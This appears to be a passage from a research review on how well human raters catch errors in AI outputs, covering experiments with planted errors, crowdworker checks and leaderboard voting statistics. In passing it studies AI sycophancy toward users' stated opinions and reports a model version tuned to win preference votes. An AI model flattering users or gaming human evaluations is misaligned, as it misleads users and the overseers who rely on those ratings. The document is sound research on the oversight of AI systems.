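People can give quite different results when they rate outputs singly than when they choose between pairs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both single ratings from 1 to 7 and choices between pairs for 500 comparisons. The two formats agreed in only about 41% of comparisons, while unrelated answers with the same totals of wins and ties would have agreed in 33%. In 45% of comparisons one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they gave opposite winners.

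A study's results therefore depend heavily on how it treats ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some experts never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Dropping ties from the analysis can also make raters look more accurate than they are. If a rater spots the defect in 20 of 100 pairs and declares the other 80 tied, she scores 100% once the ties are dropped. If she had to choose every time, she would get those 20 right and about half of the other 80, for a score of about 60%. A forced choice gives a clear baseline of 50%, the score expected from guessing, and a follow-up question about confidence can identify the guesses.

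### Time, pay and instructions

Raters who are paid by the task earn more by working faster. Zhu and colleagues paid $0.42 to $0.60 for tasks with median times of three to four minutes, or roughly $8 to $9 an hour. They paid for responses that took less than 20 seconds but discarded them and gave those tasks to other workers. A minimum time removes people who click at random, but not people who read the text without checking it.

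Attention checks have the same limit, because an attentive rater can still miss a wrong date. Hosking and colleagues included responses to a different request, and crowdworkers rated these lower than the other response in the pair over 97% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. They also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a response's statements false. One obvious fault can thus lead raters to report others that don't exist, so the sound outputs in a study should be free of obvious flaws.

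Whether raters should have access to sources depends on what the study is meant to measure. Letting them search the web measures whether they can and will check the output, while barring searches measures how much they can tell from reading it. Time limits should fit this choice, because three minutes is too short to check five citations.

Researchers also have to decide whether to warn raters that some outputs are defective. A warning will probably make raters flag more outputs, including sound ones, so the study needs plenty of sound outputs to measure false alarms. Without a warning, raters behave more as they would in ordinary use, but researchers have to ask them afterwards what they noticed. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), half of the 24 participants reported no difference between chatbots that differed in sycophancy. When researchers ask only afterwards, they cannot tell participants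 who never noticed a difference from those who noticed one and forgot it.

### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to know whether raters notice when an answer follows the user's stated opinion. They write two versions of a few hundred questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether homework helps young children learn. In one version of the homework question, the user adds that he is sure homework helps, and in the other that he is sure it doesn't.

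The model answers each version ten times, since its answers vary by chance. A question counts as dependent if the verdict matches the user's view at least nine times out of ten in both versions. It counts as independent if the model reaches the same verdict at least nine times out of ten whatever the user thinks. Questions are selected by the model's behaviour, not by what reviewers can see, so the selection does not remove the defects that are hardest to notice.

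The researchers then pick equal numbers of both kinds of question, and for each question they pick an answer that agrees with the user. If only the dependent answers agreed, raters could score well by looking for agreement. The researchers also match the answers on length and praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users often recognise sycophancy by its superlatives, so without this matching, raters could pick out dependent answers by their praise without detecting the dependence itself.

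Half of the raters, chosen at random, see one user message and its answer. The other half see both messages and both answers from the counterfactual pair. All raters judge whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion if the user had held the opposite opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a setup similar to the single-answer group's, in which participants read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply, to study the effects on their beliefs.

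Raters who see one answer should do little better than guess, because an honest and a sycophantic process can produce the same text. If they do clearly better, the researchers should look for the clue the raters used, which may be a real sign of sycophancy or a mismatch the researchers failed to remove. The task is easy for raters who see both answers when one is yes and the other is no. A harder version would use answers that differ only in emphasis, so that raters have to distinguish sycophancy from chance variation in wording.

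### How many judgements the study needs

Since half of the questions are dependent, guessing gives a success rate of 50%. Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a true rate of 60%, which is what raters achieve if they recognise one case in five and guess the rest. They choose a two-sided test at the 5% level, so that pure guessing would produce a false positive result only 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a positive result if the true rate is 60%. The number of independent judgements is

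n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve for the 5% significance level and 80% power. With 194 judgements, raters need about 111 correct answers, or 57%, for the result to count as better than guessing.

Comparing two groups of raters with each other takes more judgements than testing one group against a known rate of 50%, because chance affects both groups' results. A study needs about 388 judgements per group to distinguish a rate of 60% in one group from 50% in the other. If the researchers expect 80% from raters who see the pair and 50% from the rest, 39 judgements per group are enough.

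All these numbers assume independent judgements. The researchers could ask 20 raters for ten judgements each, but a rater who has hit on a good clue will use it every time, and one who misunderstood the question will be wrong in the same way every time. Her tenth judgement therefore adds less than a first judgement from someone new. If each rater makes m judgements, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater, the study needs

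n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

judgements. With ten per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the 194 become 369, from 37 raters. With a correlation of 0.3 they become 718, from 72 raters. Goulas and colleagues avoided this by taking only one grade from each teacher.

In Wu's choice-blindness study, 50 workers noticed 18 of 200 swaps. If the swaps had been independent, about 16 workers would have noticed at least one, but only 11 did. Depending on how the detections were divided among those 11, the correlation between swaps shown to the same worker was between 0.19 and 0.44, so the 200 swaps gave only as much information as 87 to 127 independent ones. Wu's 95% interval for the share of swaps that went unnoticed, 86.2% to 94.2%, treats all 200 as independent. Allowing for the correlation widens it to about 83% to 95% at most, which doesn't change the main finding that most swaps went unnoticed.

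If 400 raters all judge answers to the same four questions, one odd phrase in one answer could decide the result, and adding more raters would not help. The study therefore needs many different questions and an analysis that allows for differences between questions as well as between raters.

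## Experiments that score raters against known errors

In 1998 Godlee and co-workers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports commented on an average of two. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Reviewers in that trial found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of three test papers. The reviewers in both studies were judging work in their own profession, and on average they caught 25% to 33% of the flaws.

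### Altered scores from an AI judge

Dong and colleagues planted errors in an AI's work. EduPanel, the AI judge they built, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. It scores each video for a particular kind of pupil, such as a seventh-grader who knows that cells can split but doesn't know the technical terms for it.

The twelve experts first scored, without help, twelve videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They then saw EduPanel's scores and its reasons for them, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores and kept 26 for the analysis, 17 too low and 9 too high. They warned the experts that EduPanel could be wrong, but did not tell them that any scores had been altered.

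An agreement of 1 or 2 counted as a flag. By this measure the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the sound scores:

d' = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.13

Their criterion c was about 0.72, which means they leaned strongly towards accepting. The AUC, calculated from the full agreement scale, was 0.77, close to the 0.79 that a d' of 1.13 implies.

Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts flagged 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, where a 5 had become a 1 or a 1 had become a 5. Some experts who accepted an error may have been undecided, because an agreement of 3 counted as acceptance. Their average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for sound scores.

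The experts also disagreed with each other about the videos. Before they saw any AI scores, their own scores for the same item had a standard deviation of about one point. If EduPanel gave a video 4 for pacing and the researchers changed this to 2, an expert who had given it 3 would have little reason to object, since both scores are one point from their own. The researchers dropped items on which the experts had no clear consensus, but the 44% probably still reflects differences of opinion about teaching as well as missed errors.

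Dong and colleagues point out that the experts seldom revised their scores, even though they often recognised bad ones from the AI. They changed their score 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was sound. But an expert who has already given a fair score should keep it when the AI's score is wrong, so the low revision rate doesn't mean they failed to act. The direction of the changes matters more, and only 17% of the revisions on planted items moved away from the correct score and towards the planted one, which is about 11 of 312 judgements. The experts let more than half of the planted errors pass but almost never adopted them, probably because they had already scored the items themselves, unlike people who ask an AI for an answer instead of working it out.

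A false-alarm rate of 10% matters more when errors are rare. Planted errors made up about a quarter of the items in this analysis, so roughly 59% of the experts' flags were correct. If only 5% of the scores had been wrong, the same experts would have raised about four false alarms for every error they caught.

### Clinicians checking drafts

Some AI tools draft clinical notes from the audio of consultations, and others draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians are supposed to correct these drafts before they go into the record or to the patient.

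*For the record*, a review of note-taking software in dentistry and other healthcare, reports a much better result than the experiments above. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But these errors are probably easier to catch than most, because a misheard word often turns the sentence into nonsense, and a clinician who was in the room may remember what the patient said. Newer systems write fluent summaries, which can be wrong without reading oddly. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

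*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025. In the pilots, clinicians made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. Researchers commonly measured the editing by the number of changes and the length of the message. Neither measures the share of errors clinicians caught, because a doctor may rewrite the greeting and cut two paragraphs but leave a wrong dose in place. To measure that share, researchers have to plant errors in the drafts or ask a second clinician to check the sent messages.

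### Crowdworkers and confident answers

Hosking and colleagues studied errors that models made on their own. They asked five models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the tone. For an assertive tone, they told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". For a cautious tone, they told them to sound defensive and uncertain, as if they did not know the subject. In other instructions, they asked for simple or complex language. A separate group of crowdworkers rated the outputs for assertiveness and complexity, which confirmed that the instructions had worked.

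Crowdworkers then looked for seven types of error in two outputs at a time. The researchers asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but few can have had time to check many. Workers earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on both outputs.

The table shows the share of outputs in which the crowdworkers marked an error and the share in which the researchers marked one in their own checks, excluding outputs in which the model refused to answer.

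| Tone of the output | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Conflicts with the request: crowdworkers | Conflicts with the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers caught at most about 57% of the factual errors in cautious outputs, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The true rates are probably lower, because these percentages count every marked error as a real one and some marks were probably false alarms.

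Judging from the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 outputs for each tone (24.6%, for example, is 14 of 57). That is too few to establish that assertive outputs have a higher rate of factual errors than cautious ones. But the gap between researchers and crowdworkers is too large to be explained by chance. With 14 errors in 57 outputs, the true rate for assertive outputs could plausibly be as low as 15%, which is still about seven times the crowdworkers' 2.2%.

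The figures are for a panel, because the researchers combined four crowdworkers' answers by majority and counted a tie as half. An error that only one of the four noticed therefore disappears. If each worker notices an error with probability q, independently of the others, the panel's catch rate is

3q² − 2q³

A q of 0.3 gives 0.216, so individual workers may have caught around 30% of the factual errors in ordinary outputs, about the same as the BMJ reviewers. The corresponding estimates are 18% for assertive outputs and 55% for cautious ones.

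Majority voting lowers the catch rate when individual raters notice less than half of the errors. If three of Dong and colleagues' experts judged independently and decided by majority, they would catch 41% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 3% of the correct scores. If one expert's flag were enough, they would catch 82% of the errors but wrongly flag 27% of the correct scores. A hospital checking drug doses might accept that many false alarms, but a company screening millions of chatbot replies probably would not.

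Hosking and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers trust assertive answers more. Their data fit this but also suggest that a cautious tone makes people more suspicious in general. The crowdworkers marked formatting errors in 9.0% of the cautious outputs, against 3.2% of the ordinary ones, while the researchers found them in only 4.2% of the cautious outputs. The tone may therefore have changed the crowdworkers' threshold for reporting an error without changing how well they could tell true statements from false ones. Checking this would require their false-alarm rate for factual errors, which the table of overall rates does not show.

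Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers had an unaided accuracy of 75.1% on single sentences, which seems much better, but that figure also counts the sound sentences they correctly accepted. On Hosking and colleagues' ordinary outputs, a panel that never marked a factual error would have been correct about 80% of the time.

*Who Answers It Better?*, a 2023 study by Samia Kabir and co-authors cited by Hosking and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. Of the ChatGPT answers, 52% contained errors, and raters preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time. These figures do not establish that raters missed errors, because all the ChatGPT answers they preferred could have been among the 48% without errors. Showing that raters missed errors would require the preference rate for the faulty answers alone.

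### Which errors get through

Access to the evidence seems to help raters a little. Crowdworkers could find conflicts with the request by comparing two texts on the same page, but they had to look elsewhere to check facts. In ordinary outputs, they marked at most about a third of the conflicts that Hosking and colleagues found and a fifth of the factual errors. In assertive outputs, they marked at most 13% and 9%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, given how few outputs the researchers checked.

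Crowdworkers also marked only 1.2% of the assertive outputs as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. Raters can detect repetition without outside evidence, so either the crowdworkers read too quickly or the two groups disagreed about how much repetition is a fault. They may also have disagreed about some factual errors. A crowdworker might notice that a recipe calls sloes "prune plums", as one of the models did, and decide that it is close enough.

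Agreement among the crowdworkers also depended on the type of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Contradictions within a single output were too rare to compare, because the researchers found only about one for each tone.

Reviewers at the BMJ found biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Schroter and colleagues say reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. A reviewer can find faulty randomisation by reading the methods section, but presumably needs to know the earlier research to see that a paper misrepresents how it relates to that research.

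The evidence on omissions is mostly indirect. The simulation studies of clinical notes suggest that people, like Litvak's AI reviewers, find them hard to spot. A clinician can check whether each sentence in a note is true, but nothing in the note reminds her of an allergy the software left out. A checklist of what every note should contain would probably help, though not with unusual omissions.

Whether raters catch bugs in code may depend on how the model was trained as well as on the raters. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students judging the same kind of problem accepted more faulty programs after the model had gone through RLHF.

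Long and difficult answers probably make errors harder to detect. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several chatbots in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also confused correctness with relevance and consistency, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked answers to the wrong question as less factual. However, the scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the denser tasks may not have been the cause.

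### What expertise adds

The table compares catch rates from the experiments that provide them. The figure for crowdworkers is the upper limit for the panel.

| Raters | What they checked | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal reviewers (Godlee) | Eight weaknesses in one paper | about 25% | no figure |
| BMJ reviewers (Schroter and colleagues) | Nine major errors in each of three papers | 29% to 33% | no figure |
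| Teaching experts (Dong and colleagues) | 26 altered AI scores | 44% | 10% |
| Crowdworkers (Hosking and colleagues) | Factual errors in ordinary outputs | at most 21% | no figure |

The teachers had to give a verdict on every score, while the medical reviewers wrote free reports, so these results don't show that teachers detect errors better than medical researchers. A reviewer who finds two serious flaws may recommend rejection and leave the rest out, so the number of errors in a report probably understates how many the reviewer noticed. In all three BMJ papers, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had identified the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. Better reviewers may reject more papers, or finding this flaw may lead reviewers to reject.

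The researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study probably did better than the crowdworkers mostly because they took more time and care, so the gap between the two groups is not a clean measure of expertise either. The researchers call their own annotations "expert", but they study language models, and the outputs were about household tasks, products and the news. A fair test of expertise would give crowdworkers and specialists the same outputs and the same amount of time, and none of the experiments in the table does this.

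The clearest evidence that experts miss errors outside their own field is an unplanted error in one of Dong and colleagues' biology videos. The video explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that the cell copies its DNA in prophase I, the first stage of the division, but the cell does this before the division begins. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge. All had university degrees and teaching experience, but they were scoring videos in four subjects. EduPanel caught the mistake, and a biology teacher probably would have too.

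Dong and colleagues counted 16 such cases among the 86 scores they had not altered, but they call 16 an upper limit because some may be ordinary disagreements. In each case, the correct score differed from the experts' average by at least 0.8 points in the direction of EduPanel's score. The researcher who set the correct scores had also read EduPanel's comments, which may have biased the count in EduPanel's favour.

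Knowing the field therefore seems necessary for detecting some errors, but the medical reviewers' results show that it is far from sufficient. Schroter and colleagues compared reviewers who had short face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and found only small effects. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Intelligence analysts did get better at recognising AI-generated images after training, as described earlier. This may be because images can contain visual signs that people can learn in an hour, whereas flawed studies and false claims have no standard appearance.

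### Planted errors and real ones

Dong and colleagues required planted errors to be detectable without knowledge from outside the video, which would have ruled out the meiosis error. The 44% catch rate therefore excludes the kind of error that all twelve experts missed, so it is probably too high.

Planted errors can also be harder to detect than real ones. A model that gets a date wrong because it has little information about the subject may write vaguely throughout, which makes the reader suspicious. When an experimenter changes one date in a good answer, the rest of the answer gives no such warning. But the edit may create a clue that a real error would lack. EduPanel showed reasons beside each score, and Dong and colleagues do not say whether they rewrote the reasons to fit the altered scores. If they didn't, an expert could have noticed a score of 1 beside reasons that described a good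 video.

Experimenters can test how much this matters by measuring how often the same raters catch each kind of error. Dong and colleagues could have tried this, because six of the scores they had not altered were more than one point from the correct score, but they left these out of the detection analysis. They have published the experts' individual ratings, so someone else could make the comparison, although six errors would give only a rough answer.

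Errors are also more common in most experiments than in good AI outputs. Dong and colleagues altered 28% of the scores, and Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into one paper. Raters who come across an error every few minutes have a reason to keep looking. A rater who has read fifty correct answers in a row may stop checking, and a short experiment full of errors would not show this.

Telling raters they are being tested could make them more careful too, but Godlee and co-workers found little sign of it. They sent the altered paper to one group in the journal's usual way, without mentioning a study, and to another group that differed only in knowing about the study. Together, the two groups commented on an average of 1.9 weaknesses, within the range of 1.7 to 2.1 for the other groups, and no difference between groups was statistically significant. This is reassuring for research on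 professional reviewers, whose job is to look for faults whether or not they are being tested, but it is much weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for a recipe and have no particular reason to doubt it.

Asking raters about specific errors also affects their overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers check an output for a list of errors before scoring its quality, while others gave only a quality score. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely. An experiment that asks raters to look for errors before choosing the better output will therefore probably make errors seem to matter more than they do when people simply vote.

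## What preference votes reward

Most voters on public leaderboards have no instructions to look for errors. They usually vote without giving a reason, and Wu's choice-blindness experiment suggests any reasons they gave would be poor evidence. Researchers therefore compare winning and losing answers over thousands of votes. If answers with a certain fault lose more often than similar answers without it, voters are probably reacting to the fault or to something that goes with it.

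### Putting a number on a feature

Leaderboards give each model one skill score, s, and estimate the scores from the votes with the Bradley-Terry model. To find out what else wins votes, researchers add features of the two answers:

logit P(A beats B) = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and γ is that feature's coefficient. A computer finds the values of s and γ that make the actual votes most probable. Researchers can add any feature they can measure, including whether an answer agrees with the user's opinion.

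Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. They included each model's skill score so that a feature wouldn't be credited with all the success of the models that use it most. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning without the skill scores but only 11% with them, so much of the apparent appeal of bold text came from popular models using more of it.

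With a coefficient of 0.27, an answer one unit ahead on the feature beats an equally skilled model's answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.27), or about 56.7%. If its model would otherwise win 70% of the time, the probability rises to 75.3%.

The unit differs between studies. On Chatbot Arena, researchers divide the difference between the two answers by their sum, as *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) shows for length:

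(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The Chatbot Arena analysis divides the difference between two answers' citation counts by their sum, then divides the result by its standard deviation over all votes. Nine citations against three gives (9 − 3) / (9 + 3) = 0.5, and six against two also gives 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5, both count as one unit. Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the plain difference instead, so their coefficients are not comparable with those from Chatbot Arena.

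### Citations that support nothing

In March 2025 Chatbot Arena opened Search Arena, a section for models that search the web and cite what they find. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected 12,652 votes there in seven weeks and found that answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209 (*Search Arena*, 2025).

The researchers downloaded the cited pages for 780 conversations to test whether the content of the citations mattered. They used a language model to split the answers into claims and label each cited page as supporting its claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of these labels.

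Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which correspond to winning 57.2% and 56.7% of otherwise even contests. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be swayed by the mere presence of citations.

The two coefficients are fairly uncertain because they are based on only 780 votes, which gives each a standard error of roughly 2/√780, or 0.07. The difference between them is 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so voters could value irrelevant citations much less than supporting ones. The result for contradicting citations is even less certain if, as seems likely, few citations contradicted their claims.

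The "irrelevant" label also covers faults of different severity. When the researchers read such cases, they found invented connections, loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond the cited page. A voter might reasonably forgive the last of these.

Interviews with twenty people who get their news from chatbots suggest how an irrelevant citation could win votes. According to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), participants told researchers at Northwestern University that they scan citations for names like CNN and the New York Times, often without clicking the links. Some reasoned that if they trust CNN, they can trust an answer that cites it. The sample is too small to establish how common the habit is.

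### Researchers voting on scientific answers

On *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote on answers with citations. The first 102 researchers each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. In a sample of 3,000 votes, the coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant and contradicting citations combined. An answer one unit ahead in supporting citations would win 53.9% of otherwise even contests, and an answer one unit ahead in irrelevant or contradicting citations would win 46.2%.

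The total number of citations hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039. But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from the same platform and found that one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3). One standard deviation more diversity raised it by 1.8 points (0.1 to 3.5).

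Diversity here is the entropy of the citations:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Suppose answer A cites four papers once each, answer B cites the same four papers three times each, and answer C cites twelve papers once each. A and B both have a diversity of 2, and C has about 3.6. A model that includes only the number of citations treats B and C alike, because both have twelve. Hou and colleagues can separate them, and their results suggest that the researchers disliked repeated citations of the same few papers.

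This probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. An answer that cites more papers usually cites a more diverse set, and the effects of number and diversity partly cancel. Hou and colleagues also held length and unique content constant, left out ties, and let the effects vary between subjects and pairs of models.

The SciArena analysis does not cover whether the citations support the claims. The same paper comes closer to this with 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, in which some answers had citation numbers that did not match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Readers can find a mismatch without opening any source, so this result is evidence about a fault visible on the page.

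### Why the two platforms disagree

The coefficients for supporting and bad citations differ by 0.31 on SciArena but by only 0.02 on Search Arena. Assuming both studies scaled the features the same way, the gap of 0.29 has a margin of error of at least 0.22, so chance could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Answer length could explain why irrelevant citations seem to win votes at all. Longer answers contain more citations of every kind, Search Arena voters liked long answers, and Miroyan and colleagues appear not to have included length in their analysis of supporting and irrelevant citations. But leaving out length would raise the coefficients for both kinds of citation by similar amounts, so it couldn't explain why irrelevant citations seem to win as many votes as supporting ones.

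The labels differ too. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so if voters strongly disliked contradictions, the whole category could look unpopular. Their labelling model also compared each answer with only a passage retrieved from the cited paper, while the Search Arena model had the full text of the web page, so a citation labelled irrelevant on SciArena may have support elsewhere in the paper. Such mistakes would usually make the two kinds of citation look more alike, so they can't easily explain the larger difference on SciArena.

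Access to the sources is unlikely to be enough on its own. SciArena's voters could look at the cited papers, but Search Arena's voters could presumably open the cited web pages too. The two groups may differ in how often they checked the sources, or needed to. A chemist who asks about her own field may recognise a misused paper from its authors and year.

Voters also had more reason to care about citations on some questions than on others. Only 19% of requests on Search Arena were for a specific fact, and the rest included recommendations, advice and creative writing. A stray link does little harm in a list of restaurants but more in a literature review, where the citations are much of what the user wants. Miroyan and colleagues found that the number of citations affected votes most on requests for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance.

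Expertise and type of question seem the most likely explanations, but the two platforms differ in both. Researchers could separate their effects by asking specialists and ordinary users to vote on the same pairs of scientific answers.

### Length and formatting

Voters clearly favour longer answers on all these platforms except SciArena, where the evidence is mixed. The table gives the length coefficients from studies that use the Chatbot Arena approach. The figures for Chatbot Arena and RSI Arena, an experiment with AI-trained assistants, come from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

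| Votes from | Length coefficient | Share of even contests won by an answer one unit longer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Search Arena, 2025 | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| SciArena, 2025 | 0.141 | 53.5% |
| RSI Arena, first round, 2026 | 0.169 | 54.2% |
| RSI Arena, second round, 2026 | 0.394 | 59.7% |

On Search Arena, length mattered less when people wanted a single fact, with a length coefficient of 0.156, less than half the overall figure. On SciArena, Hou and colleagues found no significant effect of length after they controlled for citations and content.

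In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, but the coefficient for length was only 0.169, with a 95% interval that included zero. Longer answers also contained more lists and bold text, and some models both wrote more and answered better, so the analysis attributes the wins partly to length, partly to formatting and partly to which model wrote the answer.

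Estimates of each feature's effect are unstable when features usually occur together. The coefficient for bold text in RSI Arena was 0.223 in the first round and −0.007 in the second. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% when it was the only feature in the model, by 19% when the model included other formatting, and by 11% after Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language. An 11% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%.

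Varied vocabulary predicted wins more consistently. Answers whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied, by a measure that barely depends on length, had 17% higher odds of winning. This may be because raters like elegant writing, but precise technical terms also make vocabulary more varied, and an answer that uses them may well be better.

Bold text raised the odds by 16% when users voted after one exchange, but by only 3% when they voted after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

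### How leaderboards correct for style

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced "style control" on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The method adds answer length, headers, lists and bold text as variables in the statistical model behind the rankings. It then ranks the AI models by their skill scores alone, which estimates how they would compare if all answers had the same style. Arena reports that with style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

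*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added controls for emoji and emotional tone. The release of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 gave a reason to watch for such effects, because Meta had customised the version on the leaderboard to win human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they updated their policies. Style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025.

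Other leaderboards have similar corrections, including Compar:IA, where style control is also on by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. SciArena instead removes formatting before anyone votes. It instructs models to write plain text, and another model strips out any formatting that remains.

It is unclear whether these corrections make the rankings more accurate. Removing the effect of lists makes sense if people like them because they look thorough, but if better models use lists because they organise their answers well, the correction removes part of what makes those models better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and corrected rankings with seven tests of ability. The ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less with all seven than the raw ranking did, although no difference was statistically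 significant. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Style control also can't penalise a fault that voters miss, such as invented citations that nobody checks.

### Do votes track correctness?

Votes track ability to some extent when researchers compare whole models. On Compar:IA, the raw ranking of 38 models had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 0.75 across 32 models.

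In the RSI Arena experiment, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same starting model. The assistants' ratings from human voters correlated with their progress on benchmarks (0.73), but the assistant with the best score on a mathematics competition ranked eighth in the human ratings. After the agents received the votes and trained their assistants for three more days, the changes in human ratings were not clearly related to the changes on benchmarks (−0.19). With only ten assistants, neither correlation is precise.

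More accurate models can win more votes even if voters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 60% of the time, and A also writes more clearly. Voters who judge only by clarity will correctly rank A first, but they will also choose A's answer whenever A is wrong and B is right.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports on smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks, the models made little or no progress towards ChatGPT's ability except on tasks that their training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not most of its knowledge.

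Near-equal ratings are poor evidence of near-equal ability, especially when one model has learned to write like the other. But the benchmarks used different questions from the ones the crowdworkers rated, so the comparison does not establish that the crowdworkers accepted wrong answers. The smaller models may have done well on everyday requests and badly on exam questions.

Miroyan and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary Chatbot Arena, one with web search and one without, with citations hidden. Voters had no clear preference overall, but they significantly preferred the version with search when they asked for a specific fact. Search also greatly improved Gemini models' accuracy on a test of short factual questions. Voters may have known or checked some of the answers, or they may just have liked the exact dates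 and figures that search tends to supply.

Zhao and colleagues sampled 150 votes cast by the research community on SciArena and had an author review each one. The reviewers felt able to judge 133 of them, and called 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. But they knew how each person had voted, which may have made them lenient. When a second expert judged pairs of answers independently, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the votes were correct, since two experts can miss the same invented result.

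### What a coefficient leaves open

These coefficients are correlations. If irrelevant citations tend to appear in answers that cover more of the topic, they will seem to win votes even if voters care only about coverage. Researchers can control for coverage if they can measure it, but they can't be sure they have controlled for every such factor.

A coefficient is also an average over voters. If 10% of Search Arena's voters opened the links and marked irrelevant citations down (a coefficient of −0.5), while the other 90% were impressed by them (a coefficient of 0.36), the overall coefficient would still be about 0.27. The coefficient can therefore be positive even if some voters catch the fault every time.

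Voters may also notice a defect and choose the answer anyway. The people in the Northwestern interviews knew that chatbots make mistakes, and all twenty still preferred them to going directly to a news publisher.
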